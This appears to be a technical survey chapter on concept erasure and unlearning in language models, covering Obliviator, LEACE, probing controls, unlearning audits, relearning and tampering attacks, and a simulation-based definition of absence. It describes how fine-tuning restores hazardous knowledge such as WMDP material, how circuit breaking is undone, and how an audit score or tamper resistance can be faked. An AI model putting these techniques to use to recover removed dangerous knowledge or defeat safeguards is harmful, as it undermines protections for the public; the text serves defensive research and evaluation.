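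This explanation is incomplete for the Gaussian kernel. Its feature list is so rich that the class means agree only if the representations have exactly the same distribution in every class. If the erased vectors had met that condition, every other classifier would have failed too. But the method approximates the kernel with 1,024 features, and the network that turns the result back into vectors is also approximate. The 69 percent in the table confirms that the output did not meet the condition even for the original kernel.

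### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to impose the condition on the eraser's output directly. It uses a measure of dependence called HSIC (the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*), which adds up the squared covariances between the features of one variable and those of another:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y)=\bigl\|\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\varphi(Z),\psi(Y)\bigr)\bigr\|^2 .$$

Here $Z$ is the erased representation, and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the feature lists of two kernels. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussian ones, HSIC is zero if and only if $Z$ and $Y$ are independent. If $X$ is the original representation and $U$ the label of a task that should keep working, Obliviator trains a small network to minimise roughly

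$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y)-\tau_U\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,U)-\tau_X\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X),$$

where $\tau_U$ and $\tau_X$ set how much the other information counts. Without task labels, it leaves out the middle term. After each round of training, a second step selects functions of the output that are informative about $X$ and $U$ but have zero covariance with the features of the target. The selected functions become the input to the next round.

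The guarantee applies only when HSIC is exactly zero, and a very small value can accompany a complete leak. In the example with 20 bits, with a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width ($\gamma=1/80$), the HSIC between the bits and their product is

$$\left(\frac{1-e^{-4\gamma}}{2}\right)^{20}<10^{-32},$$

which no realistic sample could distinguish from zero. Scale matters as well. Simai and colleagues show that shrinking a variable drives its HSIC with another towards zero, although shrinking destroys no information. Obliviator normalises the vectors, which rules out this shortcut. To save computation, it also replaces the Gaussian kernel's infinite feature list with a few thousand random features, so in practice the training again tests a finite list.

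The evidence for Obliviator therefore comes from the attacks it withstood. Akbari and colleagues attacked each erased representation with ten classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. Three were training runs of a network with two hidden layers, and seven were *support vector machines* (SVMs) with a Gaussian kernel at different settings. The classifiers tried to predict gender from biographies and race from two sets of tweets, using dialect as a proxy for race. Obliviator reduced the best attack's accuracy to near the majority-class rate on all three datasets, which no earlier method in the comparison did.

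One of their additional tests shows why they needed more than one type of attack. They trained a simpler eraser, a single network without the repeated rounds. The neural-network attackers did no better than chance on its output, but an SVM was right about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions first, the neural networks did as well as the SVM, which shows that the information was in the original output but the networks had not learned to extract it.

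Another test of Obliviator checked whether a network with five hidden layers could memorise gender in its *training* data. The network's training accuracy fell to nearly chance as erasure proceeded. This is stronger evidence than failure on new examples, because it suggests that the vectors of men and women had become intermingled.

An eraser that only rearranges the vectors can defeat many probes without removing any information, and anyone who can invert it can recover the original representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) points out that some earlier methods learn invertible functions that are still only close to non-invertible at the end of training.

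### The cost in utility

Protection against nonlinear attackers has a substantial drawback. Besides their tests on BERT, Simai and colleagues compared the two versions of Obliviator with their own method on representations of biographies from three other models. They compared the methods at settings where gender could be predicted with roughly equal accuracy.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
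|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

A better method thus recovers much of the loss. Its output provably guards against every predictor if the output is exactly independent of the target and the original vector can be rebuilt perfectly from the output and the target together. Simai and colleagues state that training on a finite sample does not guarantee either condition.

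How much task accuracy erasure removes also depends on how closely the target and the task are associated. Akbari and colleagues varied this association in a test on tweets labelled happy or sad. In the most skewed version, 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives the accuracy of a sentiment classifier before erasure, and after Obliviator reduced the accuracy of race predictions to 55 percent.

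| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of the dependence. But part of the loss is unavoidable. If happy and sad tweets are equally common and split 80 to 20 in this way, a classifier whose answers are independent of dialect can be right at most 70 percent of the time, even with perfect information about the sentiment.

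### Guarding the wrong condition

When the task and the target are associated, erasing the target across the whole population may also fail to prevent the leak that matters. A study by He and colleagues considered a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive target is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. In their dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without.

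Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube from that alone, with an AUROC of 0.886, and no eraser can prevent this. The hospital can still try to prevent *conditional leakage*, which is what the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Linear guardedness does not prevent a score's averages from differing between patients with and without a tube who share a diagnosis, and He and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict. For example, suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. This score is useful for the task, and its averages give no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. But it averages 0.88 over all images with a tube and 0.11 over all those without, and linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. A linear score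 on a guarded representation must therefore either lose the diagnosis or have averages that differ between patients who share a diagnosis, depending on whether they have a tube.

Stronger erasure does not resolve the conflict. Even a representation fully independent of the tube must leak information about it within diagnosis groups if the representation is informative about the diagnosis. A leak can occur even when the task and the target are unrelated. Suppose they are independent fair coin tosses and the representation records only whether they match. The representation then encrypts the target with a one-time pad whose key is the task label, so only someone who knows the label can recover the target from it.

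To measure the leak, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained attackers on another and tested them on a third. They used either logistic regression or a small neural network as the attacker, whichever did better on validation data. The erased representations passed two common audits. One was a linear probe on the fitting data, which LEACE always passes. In the other, an attacker given only the representation reached an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the diagnosis alone allows. But an attacker also given the diagnosis reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The estimate for patients without pneumothorax is rough because each test set had only 34 images with a tube in that group.

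The same attack on face photographs gave an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left at least 91 percent of the original conditional leakage in place, measured as the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5.

He and colleagues then changed the condition with TC-LEACE, which equalises the class means within each diagnosis group instead of across all patients. On the X-rays it left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE (0.767), because the neural network can exploit nonlinear differences that neither method removes. But it did much less damage to the task. A linear classifier for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. For face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

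A badly chosen condition can increase the leak. He and colleagues tested an older method that subtracts from each vector the average effect of that patient's sensitive attribute. When the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, this subtracts too much within each diagnosis group, so the shift reveals the attribute. Conditional AUROC for the neural-network attacker was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original representations.

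### When a weak class is enough

A guarantee against a weak class may still be right if the developer knows how people will use the representation and can prevent other uses. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend choosing the protection with a specific adversary in mind. Suppose an employer wants its decisions on job applications not to depend on gender. It scores them with one fixed, binary linear classifier and keeps the representations private, so nobody gets to train a neural network on them. If men and women are equally common and no linear rule identifies gender with more than 52 percent accuracy, the accuracy theorem limits the difference between their acceptance rates to 4 percentage points.

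Guarding against every nonlinear predictor would be a poor bargain here, since Obliviator cost far more profession accuracy on BERT's biographies than LEACE did.

The employer must keep the use fixed. In the four-quadrant example, one binary classifier could report whether $x_1$ is positive and another whether $x_2$ is. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the class, but anyone who sees both can always identify it. Running a second classifier on the same representations can therefore undo the protection, even if both classifiers are linear and each passes an audit by itself.

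## Extractors that probe, query or retrain a whole model

An eraser protects vectors that a developer hands over. If the developer releases the whole model instead, the extractor can choose any input and, with white-box access, read the activations at every layer or train the model further. The equal-means theorem does not cover such extractors. Claims about them rest on measurements and on *budgets*, which limit how many queries or how much training an extractor may use.

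Even if an extractor only asks plain questions, a claim that knowledge is absent has to limit how many answers the extractor gets, as well as how revealing each one is. Suppose that a model, asked for an invented person's birth city, names the right one 10 percent of the time and each of eleven other cities about 8.2 percent of the time. One answer is hardly better than a blind guess among the twelve, which is right 8.3 percent of the time. But the most common city among 10,000 independently sampled answers is almost certainly the right one.

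### Did the probe learn the answer by itself?

A successful probe shows that a model holds the target only if the probe could not have got it elsewhere, for instance from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this *attribution problem*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 labels, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They call predicting the random labels a *control task*, and the difference between the probes' accuracies on the two tasks *selectivity*.

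| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, which its much greater capacity to memorise could explain. Control tasks can also change how layers rank. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

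Researchers now control for other shortcuts too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. A state's position alone partly predicts success, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

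Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so being bad at memorising raises a probe's selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control accuracy also depends on the model being probed, since it dropped substantially when the model had random weights instead of trained ones.

Selectivity has a further drawback for claims of absence, because an auditor who prefers selective probes may end up with weaker ones. When the facts are separate, as birth cities are, the auditor can instead use a strong probe and, as Kaleem did, test it only on people who were not in the probe's training data.

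### Did the answer come from the input?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, which applies to perfect probes. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different representations, so in principle someone could work back from the representations to the sentence $S$. Applying the data processing inequality in both directions gives

$$I(T;S)\;\ge\;I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\;\ge\;I(T;S),$$

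so the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its words' parts of speech, and the result would be the same for any model that keeps sentences distinct.

How much this matters for absence depends on what the probe is meant to recover. If a biography contains the word "she", a rich enough probe can recover the person's gender from almost any model's representation of it. But a prompt that only names an invented person does not contain their birth city, so if a probe recovers the city for people outside its training data, that information must come from the model.

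When the input does reveal part of the target, an auditor can measure what the representation adds. *Conditional probing* extends V-information, the improvement in prediction available to a chosen family of predictors, to do this. For a representation $R$ and a baseline $B$, such as the word embeddings that enter the model, the *conditional V-information* is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R).$$

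To estimate it, a researcher trains one probe on $B$ and $R$ together and another on $B$ with zeros in place of $R$, then compares their average surprise.

The conditional measure is better than probing $R$ and $B$ separately and subtracting the scores. If $B$ reveals a yes-or-no target in 90 percent of cases and $R$ reveals it only in the other 10 percent, subtraction gives −0.8 bits, which suggests that $R$ is worse than useless. The conditional measure gives 0.1 bits, the amount that $R$ adds.

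For ELMo, separate scores gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word embeddings in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between layers was of information that the word embeddings already contained.

In an unlearning audit, $B$ could be the representation of the same prompt in a reference model that was never taught the knowledge. The score would then measure how much the unlearned model adds beyond the reference model, at least for predictors in the chosen family.

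### Comparing a model with its former self

A developer may have no reference model, but does have the model from before unlearning. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, built an audit on this comparison. Let $Y$ be 1 if a text belonged to the forget set, the data that the model should forget, and 0 otherwise. Let $B$ now be the original model's representation of the text, and $U$ the unlearned model's. *Partial information decomposition* splits what $B$ and $U$ jointly reveal about $Y$ into four parts:

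$$I(Y;B,U)=I^{B}_{\mathrm{uniq}}+I^{U}_{\mathrm{uniq}}+I_{\cap}+I_{\mathrm{syn}}.$$

The two unique parts are available from only one of the models. The redundant part, $I_\cap$, is available from either, and the synergistic part only from both together. It follows that

$$I(Y;B)=I^{B}_{\mathrm{uniq}}+I_{\cap},\qquad I(Y;U)=I^{U}_{\mathrm{uniq}}+I_{\cap}.$$

Goel and colleagues call $I^{B}_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ *unlearned knowledge* and $I_\cap$ *residual knowledge*.

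Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. The audit defines redundancy by what two probes can predict while agreeing with each other. One logistic regression probe, $f_1$, reads the original model's last hidden layer, and another, $f_2$, reads the unlearned model's:

$$I_{\cap}=H(Y)-\min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\bigl[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B)+H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to } f_1(B)=f_2(U).$$

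Here $H_f$ is a probe's average surprise. In practice, the training procedure penalises disagreement instead of forbidding it.

Goel and colleagues applied the audit to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared five unlearning methods on two benchmarks, TOFU (profiles of 200 invented authors) and MUSE (news articles and Harry Potter material). Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and gradient difference (GD) also trains it to keep predicting other text well. NPO and SimNPO treat the forget set as answers to avoid. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction. The table gives residual knowledge in bits.

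| | GA | GD | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained without the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| TOFU, Gemma | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| TOFU, Qwen | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| MUSE, Llama | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | not reported |
| MUSE, Gemma | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | not reported |
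| MUSE, Qwen | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.08 | not reported |

The retrained models score close to zero on TOFU, so the higher scores of the unlearned models are unlikely to come only from differences between the texts. The MUSE results have no such control. Forgotten and other texts may differ in topic or style, and the table doesn't show how much of a score of 0.06 or 0.09 reflects such differences.

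The audit also detected differences that an output-based score missed. On TOFU, RMU left much less residual knowledge in Gemma than NPO did, even though Gemma's outputs resembled a retrained model's less after RMU (0.56, against 0.73 after NPO, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Could a score near zero be a certificate?

Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning" as it approaches zero. They also describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high estimate can show that a model retains residual knowledge, but a low one cannot rule it out.

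By the equal-means theorem, $f_2$ cannot do better than a constant prediction if the unlearned model's representations have the same mean for forgotten and other texts. Since $f_1$ has to agree with $f_2$, the residual knowledge is zero, even if a small neural network could classify every text correctly. A developer could therefore get a perfect score on a fixed set of texts by applying LEACE to the last layer. The estimate is also not a strict lower bound when the probes may disagree slightly, because this disagreement can raise the score.

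The audit also tests only for membership in the forget set. If a model recalls forgotten and retained authors equally well, a membership probe may be unable to tell them apart, even though the model answers every question about both. To certify that birth cities are absent, an auditor would have to probe for the birth city itself.

Even for membership, $I(Y;U)$ is zero only if both $I^{U}_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ and the residual knowledge are zero. For example, the original model might reveal membership for a random half of the texts, and the unlearned model for the other half. On every text, one of the two probes then has no information about membership. Because the probes must always agree, neither can do better than a constant guess, so the residual knowledge is zero even though the unlearned model still exposes half the texts. Such leaks are plausible, since unlearning can itself leave unusual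 activations or unusually low probabilities. Goel and colleagues expect $I^{U}_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ to fall as unlearning progresses but do not report it.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends on the original model, not the unlearning method. For Llama on TOFU, the sum ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. This 0.26-bit spread is more than three times RMU's residual score, so the estimates are too imprecise to support a claim about the last tenth of a bit of knowledge.

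The score is more useful as a warning. It correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in attack success unexplained.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining has its own attribution problem, because it may teach the model the forgotten data again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on other, independent ones. Kaleem later used the same kind of split for birth cities.

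They define removal as $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, the unlimited-computation definition, where $U(\theta)$ now stands for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the answer to a question. In their example, the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and the unlearned weights should have exactly the same probability distribution as if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948.

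Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. They retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every method they tested, as long as unlearning had not lowered accuracy on other questions by more than 5 percent. Correct guesses count as recovery, which raises the figure somewhat, but guessing alone cannot explain it. If the original model's accuracy were 80 percent on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would regain 31 percent of that accuracy.

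Unlearning seemed more robust when the model had learned the facts in a separate fine-tuning phase. Tests on invented people make attribution easy, but a model usually learns about those people in such a phase, so the tests may overstate how well a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

Retraining on one subject can restore forgotten knowledge of another. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fine-tuning on forgotten biology material also restored forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, which re-teaching can hardly explain. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore it. The unlearning method had apparently suppressed both subjects in a similar way, so undoing the suppression for one helped undo it for the other.

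### Absence as the cost of recovery

The split test requires independent facts, so it does not suit a skill such as translating Korean, where training on some examples should improve performance on others. A definition can instead let the attacker teach the model anything and measure how much the model's remaining knowledge reduces the attacker's work.

Let $c_A(M,s)$ be the cost for a training procedure $A$ to bring model $M$ up to a score $s$ on the target, measured in examples, tokens or computation. Let $R$ be a reference model that never learned the target. For a class of procedures $\mathcal{C}$, the target is absent from $M$ up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

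$$\min_{A\in\mathcal C}c_A(M,s)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\min_{A\in\mathcal C}c_A(R,s)\qquad\text{for every score } s.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attacker who starts from $M$ saves at most 10 percent of the resources needed to teach $R$. Under the definition, a successful attack is not extraction if it would have needed as many resources on a model without the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger mainly criticize relearning time for lacking a reliable baseline. Fifty training steps may be few or many, depending on how hard the subject is to learn. The reference model supplies that baseline, but its knowledge then affects the result.

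If the condition must hold at every score, a model cannot pass just because two learning curves happen to meet at one point. This requirement also avoids a problem with a common measure, the accuracy gained from retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that these gains are hard to compare when models start from different accuracies. A model that has forgotten less has less to regain, so its gain may be misleadingly small. The paper therefore also compares checkpoints that had almost the same accuracy before retraining.

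### Measured recovery costs

In one of the clearest comparisons, *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried four ways to remove knowledge of biology. One model learned biology and then went through RMU. A second was trained without articles labelled as biology (the weak filter), and a third was also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). The fourth was trained with their own method, *selective gradient masking*, which confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small group of parameters and sets these to zero after training.

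They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

To reach this score, an attacker needs 86 percent less biology text to retrain the RMU model than to retrain the strictly filtered model, but no less to retrain the gradient-masked model. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion original training tokens, or about 137 million. Retraining the strictly filtered model therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, and retraining the RMU model took less than a tenth.

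Shilov and colleagues caution that their models are small and that predicting Wikipedia text is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. They also checked whether gradient masking resists retraining because it makes the model worse in general. In the later stages of retraining, the gradient-masked model relearned at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model of equal general quality.

The size of RMU's disadvantage depends heavily on the type of filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an RMU model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to recover than a model trained without the flagged documents, and 13 times fewer than a model trained with individual flagged tokens removed. The gap between RMU and filtering widened as models grew.

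*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering text related to biological threats out of their training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, but that had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

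These results support a claim only about the specific budget tested. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a well-funded attacker could continue for much longer. A budget counted in training tokens also doesn't cover attackers who put the missing information into the prompt, where O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use it.

Figures from different studies are hard to combine. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that the studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. To allow comparisons, it runs nine tampering attacks on 21 openly available models.

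### The same answers at a different cost

A model can match a reference model's answers and still need less training to recover the removed knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a language model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to imitate one that had learned only English, until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster. They found the same result when the forgotten skills were multiplication and division.

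A second model, trained from random initial weights to imitate the same outputs, relearned about as slowly as the model it imitated. The two imitators had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so the difference in how fast they relearned must come from what the first had kept from its earlier training.

Training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) is called *distillation*. A developer can unlearn the target and then distill the result into a fresh model, which brings suppression closer to removal. Lee and colleagues found that this slowed relearning considerably for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when unlearning had produced a poor teacher. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the forbidden problems and only 62 percent of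 the permitted ones, and its student was less resistant to relearning than other students were.

A full distillation costs about as much as training a new model, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ is its scale and $\alpha$ is the degree of damage. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning, but the repair then took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

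The results on WMDP were weaker. Relearning slowed for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training did.

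### Slow to relearn but not ignorant

A high recovery cost can also have causes unrelated to missing knowledge. Consider a model with a single weight $w$, stored as $w=k\,u$, where $k$ is a fixed number and training adjusts $u$. For a loss $L$ and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes $u$ by $-\eta k\,\partial L/\partial w$, so it changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,k^{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

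With $k=0.1$, the model learns 100 times more slowly than with $k=1$, although it computes the same function. An attacker who notices this can make the steps 100 times larger.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) develops this point for real models. Rewriting a model's parameters in an equivalent form leaves their mutual information with the target unchanged but can greatly alter how fast the model learns. Mutual information at release therefore cannot guarantee a minimum recovery time. The paper also reports that such a change, made with little compute, makes the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* appear as resistant as the filtered one, and concludes that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

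The experiment shows that slow relearning under one attack is not evidence of absence, since the unfiltered model still has the knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the filtered model's resistance is an artefact, because showing that would require a fast attack on the filtered model. In the cost definition, the minimum over $\mathcal{C}$ has to include attacks on every equivalent form of the model.

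The choice of training algorithm can make a similar difference. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes relearning delay as a measure of unlearning and designs a method to increase it. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method and its competitors were about equally easy to reverse with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

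A model can also be harder to teach than one that never learned the target. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on text without medical content, but interspersed steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained on the filtered text alone. It easily passes the cost definition, at least for the attacks tested. But its weights depend on medical text in a way that the filtered model's do not, so being harder to teach doesn't mean it knows less.

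The value of such resistance depends on the attacker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) distinguishes accidental misuse, where slower learning helps, from motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose will not search for the fastest way to restore dangerous knowledge, so a claim about standard training algorithms may be enough in that case.

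A developer who keeps the weights private can further restrict the class of attacks. None of the unlearning methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning. But a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can reapply the unlearning update, which takes little compute, before it deploys the model again. It loses this option once it publishes the weights.

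## Simulation: a model that reveals nothing beyond a reference model

A recovery cost measures how much work a model saves an attacker. Cryptographers often use a different standard, under which something reveals nothing if a person could have produced the same results without it. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) describes this as comparing a *real world* with an *ideal world* that is secure by definition. For encryption, the adversary receives the encrypted message in the real world and only the message's length in the ideal world. A cipher is *semantically secure* if, for every efficient adversary in the real world, some efficient adversary in the ideal world is almost as likely to work out any given fact about the message.

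A simpler rule, such as "the adversary can state nothing about the message", would fail because the adversary may have known that the message is in English before seeing the ciphertext. The definition therefore gives both adversaries the same *auxiliary information*.

To prove a cipher secure, a cryptographer builds the ideal-world adversary, called a *simulator*. It makes up a key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, and runs the real-world adversary on the result. If that adversary did noticeably worse on the encrypted zeros than on the encrypted message, someone could use it to tell the two encryptions apart, which a good cipher prevents.

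Zero-knowledge proofs use the same method. Suppose a prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that connected points differ, and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours and seals each point's colour in an envelope. The verifier picks a connection, and the prover opens the two envelopes at its ends. Over enough rounds, the verifier will almost certainly catch a prover who has no valid colouring.

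The simulator has no colouring. It guesses which connection the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the envelopes at its two ends, and fills the others with junk. If the verifier picks another connection, the simulator resets the verifier to the start of the round, like restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot, and tries again. With 100 connections, this takes about 100 attempts per round. The record of the successful rounds looks just like the record of a real proof, so the verifier could have produced everything it got from the real proof alone. A cheating prover can't do this because it can't reset the verifier.

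### From protocols to models

For models, the ideal world can be one where people have access only to a reference model. Near access-freeness, a definition for copyrighted works, uses a model trained without the work in a similar way. The definition below is a template assembled from Lindell's definitions and the definitions of data deletion discussed later in this section. The closest published definition for models compares the model with the reference model directly, without a simulator.

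Suppose a computer draws the target $T$, the birth city of an invented person, Anna, from twelve cities. A developer trains a model on data that includes the city, then applies an unlearning method to get the model $M$. Training without the city gives the reference model $R$. An extractor $E$ has access to $M$ and to auxiliary information $z$, which may depend on $T$. Its output can be a guess, a transcript of answers or a copy of the weights. A simulator $S$ receives the same $z$ but has access only to $R$. A test $D$ takes an output, $T$ and $z$, and returns 0 or 1.

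$M$ reveals nothing about $T$ beyond $R$, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every extractor $E$ in the class there is an allowed simulator $S$ such that, for every kind of auxiliary information $z$ and every allowed test $D$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(E^{M}(z),T,z)=1]-\Pr[D(S^{R}(z),T,z)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

The test has to see the target. If $M$ recites Anna's city and the simulator names a random one, both name each city one time in twelve, and only a comparison with the right answer reveals the difference. When the test checks whether the output names $T$, the condition becomes

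$$\Pr[E\text{ recovers }T\text{ from }M]\;\le\;\Pr[S\text{ recovers }T\text{ from }R]+\varepsilon .$$

This is the general form of a claim of absence, with the simulator's success rate as the baseline. It also solves the hardwired-extractor problem, because a simulator, like the extractor, can print "Paris" without using a model.

The same trick works for simulators. If $M$ is one fixed model, some simulator contains a complete copy of it and can run any extractor on the copy, so every model satisfies the definition. The simulator, like the extractor, therefore has to be fixed before the computer draws the city. Real facts aren't drawn this way, but a developer could publish the simulator so that others can check that it doesn't contain the answers.

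The simplest simulator runs the extractor on $R$. This works whenever no allowed test can distinguish $M$ from $R$, because a test that distinguished the extractor's output on $M$ from its output on $R$ could be combined with the extractor to distinguish the models.

However, a model can pass without resembling the reference. Suppose $M$ gives the same answers as $R$, but in capital letters. Anyone can tell the two apart, yet $M$ passes because a simulator can capitalise the answers of $R$. $M$ also passes if it has lost some unrelated knowledge in a way that does not depend on the target. A strict version of the retraining standard would reject both models.

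### An example with invented figures

Let $\varepsilon$ be 2 percentage points, and let the test check whether the output names Anna's city. The extractor's success rates in this table are invented.

| Auxiliary information | Extractor with $M$ | Best simulator with $R$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| Anna's country, which has three of the twelve cities | 34.5% | 33.3% | 1.2 |
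| Anna's city | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The birthplaces of twelve other people, one from each city | 95% | 8.3% | 86.7 |

In the second and third rows, the extractor does far better than one in twelve, but mostly because of what it already knew. The last row shows a real leak. One of the twelve people is Anna's twin, and $M$ usually names the twin correctly, although it has lost both birthplaces. Anyone with a public register of births can then look up the city. $R$ has no information about who the twin is, so the register doesn't help the simulator. $M$ passes in the first three rows but fails the definition, because the definition covers every kind of auxiliary information.

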